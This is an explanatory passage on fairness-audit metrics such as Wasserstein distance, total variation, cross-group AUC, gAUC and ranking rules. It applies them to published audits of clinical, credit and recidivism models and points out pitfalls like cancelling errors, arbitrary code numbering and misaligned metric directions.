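Panigutti and colleagues score Doctor AI with disparity@k, the Wasserstein distance between a group's recorded and predicted diagnoses, counting only the k diagnoses that the model ranks highest. Their main analysis uses k = 30. The diagnoses are categories from the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), which merges the 8,259 different codes in the hospital's records into fewer, clinically meaningful ones.

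Errors can cancel here too. If the model predicts high blood pressure for a patient with a valve disorder, and a valve disorder for a patient with high blood pressure, both diagnoses occur as often in the predictions as in the records. The distance is 0 even though both patients got the wrong diagnosis. The inspection step in FairLens wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it also compares only frequencies. The explanation step compares predictions visit by visit, but only for a diagnosis that the auditor has already picked.

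Disparity@k can detect errors that consistently go in the same direction, such as the excess of high blood pressure that the audit found across groups, because these errors add up.

Panigutti and colleagues support their choice of the Wasserstein distance by citing its earlier use in training multi-label models and in adjusting a classifier's output for fairness. The work on adjusting outputs compares groups with one another, so it only weakly supports using the distance to measure error within a group.

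### The cost of confusing two diagnoses

Suppose a tenth of the predictions in a group have code 1 when the correct code is 2. If the ground distance is the difference between code numbers, correcting them means moving 0.1 of probability by one step, so W₁ is 0.1. If the correct code is 9, W₁ is 0.8, which is eight times as large only because of how the diagnoses were numbered. In the CCS list, heart valve disorders are number 96, essential hypertension (high blood pressure) is 98 and falls are 2603, so the ground distance from a valve disorder is 2 to hypertension and 2,507 to a fall.

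The numbering can even change which group ranks worst. Suppose 0.1 of the probability has to move from code 1 to code 9 for older patients, and 0.3 has to move from code 1 to code 2 for younger ones. The scores are 0.8 and 0.3, so older patients rank worst. If the hospital swaps the numbers 2 and 9, the predictions stay the same, but the scores become 0.1 and 2.4, and younger patients rank worst.

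Total variation avoids this by setting the ground distance between any two different diagnoses to 1. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. In the example, it is 0.1 for older patients and 0.3 for younger ones, regardless of how the hospital numbers the codes. Its drawback is that it counts every confusion equally, even one between two nearly identical conditions.

Basing the ground distance on a medical hierarchy is a compromise. ICD-9, the coding system behind the hospital's records, is a tree in which specific codes branch off from general ones. *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications* (Panigutti, 2022) uses this tree to help explain a model's predictions, and gives the example of codes 276.1, 276.2 and 276.4, which share the parent 276. An auditor could use the same tree to set the ground distance to 0.2 for two codes that share a parent and 1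 for any other pair. If a tenth of the predictions had 276.4 in place of 276.2 (acidosis), W₁ would be 0.02, and if they had congestive heart failure in place of acidosis, it would be 0.1.

Distance in the tree doesn't measure harm, though, because two codes with the same parent may need different treatments and two distant codes may need the same one. The auditor would have to ask doctors how harmful it is to mistake one code for another, much as net benefit requires asking them for a threshold.

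### Which ground distance did FairLens use?

The FairLens paper doesn't specify this, and neither does the description in the 2020 preprint by Panigutti and colleagues or the account of the audit in Panigutti's thesis.

The group scores plotted in the thesis, which range from about 0.0004 to 0.0016, help narrow down which distance FairLens used. For Asian patients over 65, the predicted frequencies of the three most over-predicted diagnoses exceed the true ones by 0.023, 0.020 and 0.016. Total variation must be at least the sum of these differences, 0.059, which is more than 30 times the highest plotted score. A distance based on the raw code numbers would be at least as large, because any two codes are at least 1 apart. So if the scores come from the same frequencies, FairLens used neither distance in its plain form.

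A rescaled version of either could give numbers this small, as could a calculation that treats the two lists of frequencies as plain numbers. SciPy, a widely used Python library, does the latter if the user gives its one-dimensional Wasserstein function the frequencies without the positions of the outcomes. The function then in effect sorts each list and compares the frequencies rank by rank. If the model predicted hypertension 30% of the time and asthma 10%, and the true shares were the other way round, the result would be 0. There is no evidence that FairLens made this calculation, and the size of the scores doesn't show which calculation it used. But these calculations would rank groups differently, so anybody who reuses the method should choose the ground distance first and report it.

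The paper also doesn't specify whether the 30 diagnoses on the model's list are weighted equally or by their estimated probabilities. With equal weights, even a model that finds every recorded diagnosis can't score 0. If a visit has 10 recorded diagnoses and all are on the list, each makes up a tenth of the actual distribution but only a thirtieth of the predicted one, and total variation is 0.67. With 25 recorded diagnoses, all on the list, it is 0.17. Equal weights would therefore make patients with few diagnoses look badly served, whereas recall@30 can do the same for patients with very many.

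### Comparing the scores of two groups

An auditor can also use W₁ to measure how much the model's output for one group differs from its output for everyone. The model in the scan example flags 990 of the 3,000 people, or 33%. It flags 50% of group A, 10% of B and 39% of C, so the distances are 0.17, 0.23 and 0.06. By this measure B is worst and C is best, but C was worst when the auditor compared predictions with the truth.

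This distance doesn't measure error. A perfect model would flag exactly the people who are ill, which is 50% of A, 10% of B and 30% of C, against 30% overall, so its distances would be 0.20, 0.20 and 0. The distances are all zero only if the model's outputs have the same distribution in every group, a condition known as demographic parity. *EquiPy* (2025), which describes a software package for making predictions fairer, cites regression methods designed to achieve this condition by minimising the Wasserstein distance across groups.

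Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, point out that demographic parity conflicts with perfect prediction whenever base rates differ between groups. They therefore also compare groups among people who had the same outcome, for example only borrowers who repaid their loans. A perfect model has zero disparity in these comparisons.

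All three work at SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, and their problem is typical of credit scoring. One company calculates the score and others decide how to use it, so there is no single threshold or confusion matrix to audit. They solve this by averaging over every possible threshold.

At a threshold s, a lender accepts everybody with a score above s, which is a share 1 − F(s) of the group. The gap between two groups' acceptance rates is therefore the gap between their cumulative distribution functions. Averaging its absolute size over a score range of length L gives

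average gap = (1/L) ∫ |Fₐ(s) − F_b(s)| ds = W₁ / L

W₁ divided by the score range is thus the expected gap in acceptance rates at a randomly chosen threshold. For example, suppose each group has two borrowers, all of whom would repay. On a scale from 0 to 100, the borrowers in group a score 40 and 80, and those in group b score 30 and 70. A threshold between 30 and 40 accepts both borrowers in a but only one in b, so the gap is 0.5. A threshold between 70 and 80 accepts one borrower in a and none in b, so the gap is again 0.5. Anywhere else the gap is zero. These two intervals cover a fifth of the scale, so the average gap is 0.10. W₁ is 10, because each of b's borrowers would have to gain 10 points to match a's, and dividing by the range of 100 also gives 0.10.

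The average gap is at least the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by the score range. Becker and colleagues also define a calibration gap, which compares how often people with the same score have the favourable outcome in each group, but it isn't a Wasserstein distance.

### Scores that somebody has rescaled

The plain average has a weakness that a company could exploit. Suppose the credit bureau in the example relabels a score of 30 as 39 and a score of 70 as 79, and leaves 40 and 80 unchanged. The ranking stays the same, so a lender that adjusts its threshold can make the same decisions as before. But W₁ falls from 10 to 1, and the average gap falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

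It can also happen unintentionally. Logistic regression, a common way of building risk scores, produces a linear score and converts it to a probability. The two rank people in the same order but generally give different distances.

Becker and colleagues solve this by weighting each threshold by the number of people with that score. This is the same as using the score of a randomly chosen person as the threshold, rather than a random point on the scale. If the four borrowers are the whole population, the thresholds are 30, 40, 70 and 80, and the gaps of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0 average 0.25. The relabelling leaves this average unchanged because it depends only on the order of people's scores. The average is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' ranks in the whole population.

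Ranks are the right basis when people use the score only to accept or reject. They are less suitable when the score sets a price, such as a loan's interest rate. A 10-point difference might then cost a borrower a substantial amount and a 1-point difference hardly anything, so a rescaling that changes prices also changes how the groups fare. The auditor could instead measure the unstandardised distance between the groups' prices.

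A distance has no sign, so it doesn't tell the auditor which group is worse off. Becker and colleagues split the average into a positive part, from thresholds at which the group of interest does better, and a negative part, from thresholds at which it does worse. In the credit example, the entire gap disadvantages group b. With real data, both parts are often above zero, because one group may do better at low thresholds and worse at high ones.

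### Results on three public datasets

Becker and colleagues first tried the measures on COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 7,214 people. Among those who did not reoffend, the average gap between Black and white defendants was 0.161. This means that with the threshold set at a random defendant's score, Black defendants were about 16 percentage points less likely to fall on the favourable side of it. Among those who did reoffend, the gap was 0.154. Both gaps disadvantaged Black defendants at every threshold. The calibration gap was 0.034, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero in a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see what chance alone would produce.

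Becker and colleagues compared two logistic regressions on the German Credit dataset of 1,000 borrowers, one that used sex as an input and one that did not. Removing sex reduced the average gap among good borrowers from 0.083, 99% of which was against women, to 0.048, 93% of which was in their favour. They present this as a reason to report the two parts of the gap separately. The reversal may be noise, since the smaller gap had a p-value of 0.32.

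Their largest test used 32,561 people from the Adult dataset and models that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. XGBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees, also used sex as an input:

| Gap between women and men | Logistic regression | Same, without sex | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners, standardised | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| Other people, standardised | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
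| High earners, plain average | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| Other people, plain average | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| Between ROC curves | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

Nearly all of each gap in the first four rows was against women. The weighting affects which income group appears to have the larger gap. For the logistic regression with sex as an input, the plain average is larger among high earners, while the standardised average is larger among everyone else. Most people in the data earn less than $50,000 and have low scores, so the standardised average gives more weight to low thresholds. Choosing between models is similarly difficult for an auditor, because XGBoost has the smallest gap among high earners, but the logistic regression without sex has the smallest among everyone else.

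### Why the ROC comparison points the other way

The last row of the table compares the groups' ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the AUROC. For all three models, 98% of the gap between the curves was in favour of women, although women had lower acceptance rates at almost every threshold.

The two results are compatible. A group's ROC curve depends only on how well the scores separate its own members. Subtracting 10 points from every woman's score doesn't change the curve for women, because their order stays the same, but it puts more women below any threshold that applies to everybody. The COMPAS data show the same pattern, with a ROC gap of only 0.016 compared with the gaps of 0.161 and 0.154.

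A cross-group ROC comparison, which compares people with a good outcome in one group to people with a bad outcome in the other, does detect such a shift. On COMPAS it gave 0.273. Becker and colleagues built an artificial example in which it fails too. They drew scores from normal distributions, with good borrowers' scores averaging 1.0r in one group and 1.2r in the other. As r increased, the gap between the two groups' good borrowers widened, but neither ROC measure detected it, because both sets of scores had risen so far above those of the bad borrowers that good and bad were almost perfectly separated in every combination of groups.

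They also prove that if the distances among good borrowers and among bad borrowers are both zero, both ROC gaps must be zero, but the reverse does not hold. They conclude that their measures outperform ROC-based ones, which is right for detecting unequal treatment at a common threshold. But an auditor who wants to know how well the model separates ill from healthy people within a group still needs that group's AUROC. AUROC can also be computed for one group alone, whereas Becker's distances always compare two groups.

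### Equal averages, unequal treatment

In *Everything is Relative*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown (2021) use a hypothetical college to argue for the Wasserstein distance. The college admits a quarter of the applicants from each of two schools. Every applicant from School A, an expensive private school, has a 25% chance of admission. At School B, a public school, the top quarter of students by grades always get in and the rest never do. A common legal test flags a disparity if one school's admission rate is less than 80% of the other's. The college passes this test because the two rates are equal.

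Every student at School A has an admission chance of 0.25, while at School B three quarters of students have a chance of 0 and one quarter have a chance of 1. Turning one distribution into the other means moving students' chances by an average distance of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use a variant, Wasserstein-2, which squares each distance before averaging and then takes the square root, so that long moves count for more. For these two schools, it gives 0.43.

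This works only if the auditor knows each applicant's chance of admission. Real records contain only decisions, and both schools have 25% admitted and 75% rejected, so the distance is zero. The auditor would first have to estimate the chances from grades and other information, and the result would depend on that estimate. The distance also doesn't identify what is unfair about the policy. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues consider it unfair to the lower three quarters of School B, but somebody else could object that School A's good students have to enter a lottery.

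Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give an example in which even the auditor's comparison of groups has to change. A lender approves half of all men and half of all women:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
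| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

At every income level, women's approval rate is 20 points lower than men's, but more women have high incomes, so the distance between all men's decisions and all women's decisions is zero. Ghassemi and colleagues calculate a distance within each income level and then combine the results. Here the distance is 0.20 at every level, so any weighted average is also 0.20. With real data, the distances would differ between levels, and the auditor would have to decide how much weight to give each level.

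One advantage of the Wasserstein distance is that calculating it also produces a transport plan, which matches people in one distribution with people in the other so that the total distance between matches is as small as possible. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues applied this to COMPAS by fitting two models that predict risk from criminal history, one trained on actual re-arrests and the other on COMPAS's labels. The plan between the two sets of predicted risks matched 48.3% of the Black defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk with white defendants rated low-risk.

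They then measured how much the matched people differed in other respects. This can reveal errors that cancel out in the distance itself, because a healthy person whom the model flagged would be matched with an ill person who has different symptoms. But it requires another ground distance, this time between people.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Jensen–Shannon

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, whereas W₁ adds up the gaps. For credit scores, it is the difference in acceptance rates between two groups at the threshold where that difference is largest. Becker and colleagues suggest penalising large gaps more heavily than small ones, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the limiting case, in which only the largest gap counts.

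The two distances can rank groups in opposite order. Suppose the acceptance rate for one minority is 4 points too low at every threshold, while for another it is 30 points too low at thresholds between 48 and 52 and correct everywhere else. The first minority has the larger average gap (0.04 against 0.012), but the second has the larger maximum gap (0.30 against 0.04). If the lender's threshold is 50, the second minority is much worse off. An auditor who knows the threshold should compare acceptance rates there. If the auditor knows only a range, such as the 5% to 40% that clinicians proposed for ovarian tumours, it makes sense to average over that range alone, since nobody would use the other thresholds.

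The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each of two distributions is from their midpoint, using the logarithms of the ratios between their probabilities. It has no connection with thresholds. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Using the midpoint keeps it finite, whereas the simpler Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two distributions directly, becomes infinite if one of them contains an outcome that never occurs in the other, such as a rare diagnosis that the model never predicts.

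These alternatives ignore how far apart the outcomes are. In the hospital-stay example, suppose the longest stay is 30 nights instead of 3, with the same shares as before:

| | Longest stay 3 nights | Longest stay 30 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total variation | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.096 | 0.096 |

W₁ is the better choice for hospital stays because predicting one night for somebody who stays 30 is a worse mistake than predicting one night for somebody who stays three. For diagnoses without an agreed ground distance, total variation or Jensen–Shannon is safer. Kolmogorov–Smirnov isn't, because it needs ordered outcomes and would therefore depend on the arbitrary code numbers.

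None of these distances solves the problem of errors that cancel, because each is zero when the two distributions are the same, regardless of who received which prediction. With yes-or-no predictions, total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov equal W₁.

Jensen–Shannon gives a different ranking from W₁ for yes-or-no predictions because it is more sensitive to changes in rare outcomes. Suppose 1% of one group have a disease and the model flags 5%, while in another group 45% have it and the model flags 52%. W₁ is 0.04 for the first group and 0.07 for the second, so the second ranks worst. Jensen–Shannon is 0.011 for the first and 0.004 for the second, so the first ranks worst. In the first group, the model flags five times as many people as have the disease, but the excess is 40 people per 1,000, compared with 70 in the second.

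## What a custom score must satisfy to order groups

FairLens accepts any custom disparity function whose results can be used for ranking, but Panigutti and colleagues don't say what that requires. A ranking needs a relation, such as "is served at least as badly as", that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two groups, the relation holds in at least one direction. Transitive means that if A is served at least as badly as B, and B at least as badly as C, then A is served at least as badly as C.

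A function that gives every group one real number has both properties because real numbers are ordered. Conversely, *A transitive test is a test for a univariate parameter* (2015), a blog post about statistical tests, explains that a method of comparison whose results never contradict each other almost always amounts to comparing one number per group. The exceptions involve infinitely many possible results. If there are finitely many groups, an auditor can always use each group's rank as its number.

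A score with these two properties can order groups, but the order may be meaningless. For example, the number of letters in a group's name has both properties. For the order to reflect how the model performs, the auditor also has to know which end of the scale is bad, measure every group against the same target, make the scores comparable across group sizes, and have a rule for ties.

### Groups that have no score

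Suppose the scan audit gains a group D of 40 people, none of whom is ill and none of whom the model flags. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which for D is 0/0. The auditor can leave D out or give it a conventional value:

| Treatment of D | Ranking by F1, worst to best |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | B, C, A |
| Set F1 to 0 | D, B, C, A |
| Set F1 to 1 | B, C, A, D |

If F1 is set to 0 for group D, the auditor will look for problems in a group where the model made no mistakes. Setting it to 1 is easier to defend, but if the model then flags one healthy person in D, F1 becomes 0/1 and D moves from best to worst. In any group with nobody ill, F1 is either 0 or undefined, so it doesn't distinguish one false alarm from forty.

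Leaving D out avoids both problems but makes the ranking incomplete, and a reader who doesn't see D near the top may assume that the model did well there. It is probably best to list D separately, with its size and false positive rate (0/40). The audit provides no evidence on whether the model would detect illness in someone from D.

Researchers use opposite conventions for scoring a correct empty prediction. *MISm* (2022), a paper on finding diseased areas in medical images, describes the Dice score (F1 applied to pixels) as 0 when an image contains nothing to find, even if the model correctly marks nothing. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025) gives a perfect score of 1 when the true and predicted label sets are both empty.

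*MISm* also considers using specificity for images with nothing to find, and shows why that is unsatisfactory. A model that wrongly marks 5,000 of 60,000 pixels still has a specificity of 0.92. In an audit, a group with that specificity would appear better served than group A, whose F1 is 0.80, although the two scores measure different things.

A convention for undefined values can also favour a bad model, as *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) points out. The false discovery rate, FP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged people who are healthy, and it is undefined when the model flags nobody. If the auditor sets it to 0, a model that flags nobody in a group gets a perfect disparity score there while missing every ill person. The paper instead replaces undefined values with a constant that always puts such a model at a disadvantage.

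Software often makes the choice silently. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, found that the widely used Python library scikit-learn returns an undefined precision as 0, 1 or "not a number", depending on one option. They also calculated macro F1 for three classes, one of which was absent from both the data and the predictions. The result was 0.667 when the library inferred the classes from the data and 0.444 when they supplied all three. In an audit of diagnoses, such a setting could change a group's score by that much if a rare disease never occurs in the group.

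Infinite values cause a similar problem. A percentage error divides by the true value, so one patient who stays in hospital for zero nights can make a group's average infinite. In a test by Baygin and colleagues, scikit-learn returned 4.5 × 10¹⁴ instead of infinity. Without the one case whose true value was zero, the average was 0.432. An auditor who sorted groups by the larger figure would put that group at the top because of a single case.

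### Several numbers per group

Error rates usually come in pairs, and a pair of rates gives only a partial order of the groups. In the scan example, the false negative and false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.20 for A, 0.50 and 0.06 for B, and 0.10 and 0.17 for C. A is worse than C on both, so it ranks as worse served however the auditor weighs the two rates. B has the worst false negative rate and the best false positive rate, so its rank depends on that weighting.

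The auditor can complete it by choosing a weight w for the false negative rate and 1 − w for the false positive rate:

| Weight on false negatives | Worst to best |
|---|---|
| Below 0.22 | A, C, B |
| 0.22 to 0.325 | A, B, C |
| Above 0.325 | B, A, C |

Equal weights give the same order as balanced accuracy. No weight puts C above A, so the auditor can report this without justifying a choice of weight.

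Another way to complete the order is to rank by one number and use the other only to break ties. *A transitive test is a test for a univariate parameter* discusses this rule as one of the exceptions that a single real number cannot reproduce when the possible values are unlimited. The rule needs no weights, but the second number has almost no influence. If the auditor ranks by false negative rate first, a group with a rate of 0.201 ranks worse than one with 0.200, even if the model flags every healthy person in the second group.

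### Comparisons that go in a circle

Some methods compare groups two at a time and never score them individually. An auditor could, for example, call one group worse served than another if a randomly chosen member of the first is more likely than not to have the larger error. Suppose a model predicts length of stay, and its errors for nine patients, in nights, are as follows:

| Patients | Errors |
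|---|---|
| Surgical | 2, 4, 9 |
| Cardiac | 1, 6, 8 |
| Stroke | 3, 5, 7 |

Of the nine ways to pair a surgical patient with a cardiac patient, the surgical patient has the larger error in five, because 2 and 4 each exceed 1, and 9 exceeds all three cardiac errors. A randomly chosen surgical patient is therefore worse served than a randomly chosen cardiac patient with probability 5/9. By the same count, cardiac patients are worse served than stroke patients, and stroke patients are worse served than surgical patients, each with probability 5/9. Each group is worse served than one of the others and better served than the other, so these comparisons can't identify a worst-served group. The mean error is five nights in all three groups, so ranking them by mean error would produce a tie.

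Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, found such a cycle in a clinical trial with four treatment arms and 25,371 people. Patients in arm A tended to outlive those in B, B those in C, C those in D, and D those in A. The differences were very small, but a larger trial wouldn't necessarily remove the cycle, because cycles can be a property of the underlying distributions. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) adds that cycles can arise when researchers follow some patients for longer than others.

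Demler and Demler also identify cases where cycles can't occur. Comparisons of means never form a cycle, and neither do comparisons of yes-or-no results, including error rates. Three groups can't form a cycle if the probability in every comparison is above about 0.618, and no cycle of any length can have all its probabilities above 0.75. The probability in the hospital example is 5/9, or about 0.556, which is well within the range where cycles can occur.

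One remedy for cyclic rankings is to compare each group with all the groups pooled. *Success-Odds* (2020) does this for three dice that each beat the next in a cycle, and all three get equal scores. The surgical, cardiac and stroke patients also get equal scores under this method.

Pooling always produces an order, but the order depends on who is in the pool, as *When is population mean rank a thing?* (2023) explains. If only the surgical and cardiac patients are pooled and their six errors are ranked from smallest to largest, the mean rank is 3.67 for surgical patients and 3.33 for cardiac patients, so surgical patients are worse served. Adding three orthopaedic patients, each with an error of five nights, changes the mean ranks to 4.67 for surgical patients and 5.33 for cardiac patients. The order reverses although nobody's error has changed. An auditor who ranks everyone in a fixed dataset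 can add groups to the comparison without changing the order of the others, since the added groups' members are already in the pool. The order may still change when new data arrive.

### From cross-group AUC to one number

The AUROC (AUC) also compares people in pairs, each with one person with the disease (a case) and one without it (a control). The within-group AUC gives one number per group, so it can order the groups, but it doesn't detect when a model rates everyone in one group too low.

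*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) introduced the cross-group AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example from one group above a random negative example from another. For a model trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, the within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, which suggests that the model served Black defendants slightly better. However, it had only a 0.604 probability of rating a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently. With the races swapped, the probability was 0.813.

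For k groups there are k² such numbers, including the within-group ones, so the 340 groups in FairLens would have 115,600. Kallus and Zhou also offer a version with two numbers per group. The first compares the group's non-reoffenders with all reoffenders, and was 0.698 for Black defendants and 0.781 for white defendants. The second compares the group's reoffenders with all non-reoffenders, and was 0.766 for Black defendants and 0.641 for white defendants. Black defendants do worse on the first number and white defendants on the second, so this is again only a partial order. We would expect both differences if the model rated Black defendants as too dangerous relative to white ones.

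In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) reduce all this to one number per group, the group-level AUC (gAUC). It is the share of case–control pairs that the model orders correctly, counting every pair in which at least one person belongs to the group.

They tested it on PREVENT, an equation that predicts cardiovascular disease, using the health records of 166,088 Americans. They also tested a similar measure, gCI, which takes account of when the disease occurred. It extends the concordance index (CI), the probability that the person who fell ill earlier had the higher predicted risk:

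| | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.785 |
| gAUC | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.710 |
| Within-group CI | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| gCI | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.840 |

Asian patients have the best within-group AUC and the best gCI of the three groups, but the worst gAUC. Hispanic patients also have a worse gAUC than non-Hispanic patients (0.710 against 0.785) but a better gCI (0.841 against 0.775). Wang and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical" and don't explain the reversal. Both measures satisfy the formal conditions for a ranking, but an auditor who had only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the other gives the opposite result.

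The simplification also has a drawback, because the gAUC doesn't distinguish whether the group's member is the case or the control. A wrongly ordered pair therefore counts against both people's groups. Suppose the model gives an ill man a risk of 0.4 and a healthy man 0.2, and gives an ill woman 0.8 and a healthy woman 0.6. The only pair in the wrong order is the ill man and the healthy woman. The gAUC is 2/3 for both men and women, but if the hospital can scan only two people, it will scan both women and miss the ill man.

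With only two groups, both share the same cross-group pairs, so any difference in gAUC comes from the within-group pairs and their weight. If all four kinds of pair were equally common in the COMPAS data, the gAUC would be 0.718 for Black defendants and 0.706 for white defendants. The large gap between the two cross-group values, 0.604 and 0.813, would not show up in the ranking.

The mix of within-group and cross-group pairs also changes with group size. If a group makes up a share p of both cases and controls, within-group pairs are p / (2 − p) of all the pairs used in its gAUC. That would be about 5% for Asian patients, who are 9.4% of the PREVENT test data, and 53% for white patients, who are 69%. The gAUC of a small group therefore mostly reflects comparisons with people outside it, and comparisons among its own members count for more as the group's share grows. The gAUC is useful for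 finding groups whose risks are out of line with everyone else's, but an auditor should look at the cross-group numbers before deciding who is harmed.

### Which end is worst

FairLens does not specify whether a higher score should mean that a group is served better or worse. An auditor who sorted groups from the highest score to the lowest would start with the best-served group when using accuracy, but with the worst-served group when using the Wasserstein distance.

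A mix-up of this kind can look like a research finding. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, reports strong disagreement between fairness metrics for two face recognition models. The groups were not demographic. Alsayed sorted the people in a public set of photographs by the first letter of their names, as a stand-in for real groups. One table gives these results:

| Initial | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
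|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three measures rank the groups in the same order, with S–Z worst, and Alsayed describes the table as showing that some groups do consistently worse.

Alsayed quantifies disagreement between measures with an index that first rescales each measure so that its lowest group value is 0 and its highest is 1. For each pair of measures, the index averages the gaps between the rescaled values and the gaps between the ranks separately, then weights the two averages equally. The index is the mean over all pairs, and 0 means perfect agreement.

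Recalculating the index from the table shows how much direction matters. If accuracy keeps its usual direction, A–F gets a rescaled value of 1 for accuracy and 0 for both error rates, and S–Z gets the reverse:

| Pair of measures | Value gap | Rank gap | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, false positives | 0.707 | 2 | 1.354 |
| Accuracy, false negatives | 0.690 | 2 | 1.345 |
| False positives, false negatives | 0.050 | 0 | 0.025 |

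The mean is 0.91. If the auditor first subtracts accuracy from 1, so that higher is worse for all three measures, every rank gap is 0 and the index falls to 0.02. (Neither figure appears in the paper.)

Alsayed reports values from 1.10 to 1.14 and treats anything above 1 as substantial disagreement. The paper doesn't mention aligning the directions, and the rescaling formula doesn't align them. This doesn't prove that the published values are an artefact, because they come from thresholds between 0.20 and 0.28 and the table appears to come from a different threshold. But they can't count as evidence of disagreement until somebody repeats the calculation with the directions aligned.

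The table's accuracies are also inconsistent with the success rates in the two classes. Accuracy is a weighted average of those rates, so it must lie between them. For A–F, the rates are 0.95 and 0.97, but the accuracy is 0.90. The other three rows have the same error. Baygin and colleagues demonstrate this check on an invented set of results, and an auditor can run it on any table that gives accuracy with both error rates.

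Some measures are best at a middle value and get worse in both directions. The calibration slope is 1 when a model's predicted risks are spread out correctly, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are too moderate. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of predictions with the same AUC and slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. Sorting by slope would put the best set in the middle, so the auditor has to rank by distance from 1. The choice of distance matters too. By subtraction, 2.08 is more than twice as far from 1 as 0.52 is, but by ratio the two are almost equally far, since one is about double and the other about half.

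### One target, all sizes

A score with a clear direction can still treat groups differently if it compares each one with a different target. Suppose overall accuracy is 0.90, and the auditor scores each group by how far its accuracy falls below that of everybody outside it. Patients over 65 are half of the data and have an accuracy of 0.86, so everybody else must have 0.94, and the gap is 0.08. Patients on Medicaid are a tenth of the data and have an accuracy of 0.84, so everybody else must have 0.907, and the gap is 0.067. Older patients rank as worse served than Medicaid patients, although the model is right more often for them, because a larger group has more effect on overall accuracy and its target therefore lies further from the overall figure. With one target for both groups, whether 0.90 or perfect accuracy, Medicaid patients rank as worse served.

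Scores that count errors are often not comparable across group sizes. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) examines an older score, the average ranking loss. For each ill person, it counts the healthy people in the same group to whom the model gave a higher risk, then averages these counts. An AUC of 0.80 therefore means a loss of 2 in a group with 10 healthy people and 200 in a group with 1,000. When Siegl and colleagues searched a census dataset for the worst-served groups, the top five by this loss averaged 8,000 members. The top five by AUC averaged 25, barely above the minimum of 20, which is a sign of chance results in small groups.

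Siegl and colleagues let the auditor set how much group size matters by multiplying each group's AUC shortfall by its size to the power α. If one group has 400 people and a shortfall of 0.10, and another has 100 people and a shortfall of 0.30, the smaller group ranks as worse when α = 0. When α = 1, the scores are 40 and 30, so the larger group ranks as worse. The order switches at about α = 0.79. Neither order is wrong, since the first prioritizes severity and the second the number of people affected, but the auditor should choose α before seeing the ranking.

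They offer a similar factor for class balance, the ratio of the smaller class to the larger. It is 0 for a group in which everybody is ill. Multiplying by it gives that group a score of 0, the same as a group for which the model performs exactly as well as it does overall, so a group that the auditor can't judge properly looks average.

### Ties

Small groups often tie because their scores can take only a few values. Accuracy in a group of 10 people, for example, has only 11 possible values. Rounding adds more ties. Panigutti and colleagues list the worst group in each of nine size ranges, and four of the nine have a score of 0.86. These four groups overlap heavily. One is the 3,894 hospital visits by white men over 65. Two of the others are the 2,783 of those visits covered by Medicare and the 1,082 covered by other insurance, so an auditor who studied all three groups would study most of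 the visits twice.

Most sorting programs leave tied groups in their original table order, which may be alphabetical. The auditor can avoid this by giving tied groups the same rank or breaking ties with a second number, such as group size.

Treating near-ties as ties can break the ordering, because "equally badly served" may no longer be transitive. If scores within 0.02 of each other count as equal, a group with 0.200 ties with one that has 0.215, and that group ties with one that has 0.230, but the first and third don't tie. Sorting the scores into fixed bands, such as 0.20 to 0.22, restores transitivity but separates some groups whose scores are almost equal.

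### Scores from different runs

Any transformation that keeps larger scores larger also keeps the ranking. An auditor can double all the scores, take their logarithms if they are positive, or divide them by the highest one, and the same group will still rank first. But dividing by the highest score makes scores from different runs of the audit impossible to compare.

Panigutti and colleagues report normalised scores, and the highest score in each of the two audits they tabulate is exactly 1.00. They don't give the formula, but dividing by the highest score would produce this. Asian patients over 65 scored 0.88 in the main audit and 0.40 in the audit of a second model, which the researchers deliberately trained on skewed data. If the scores are shares of the maximum, a 2.2-fold increase in the top group's raw score would produce the same drop with no change for these patients, so the drop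 doesn't show that the second model served them better.

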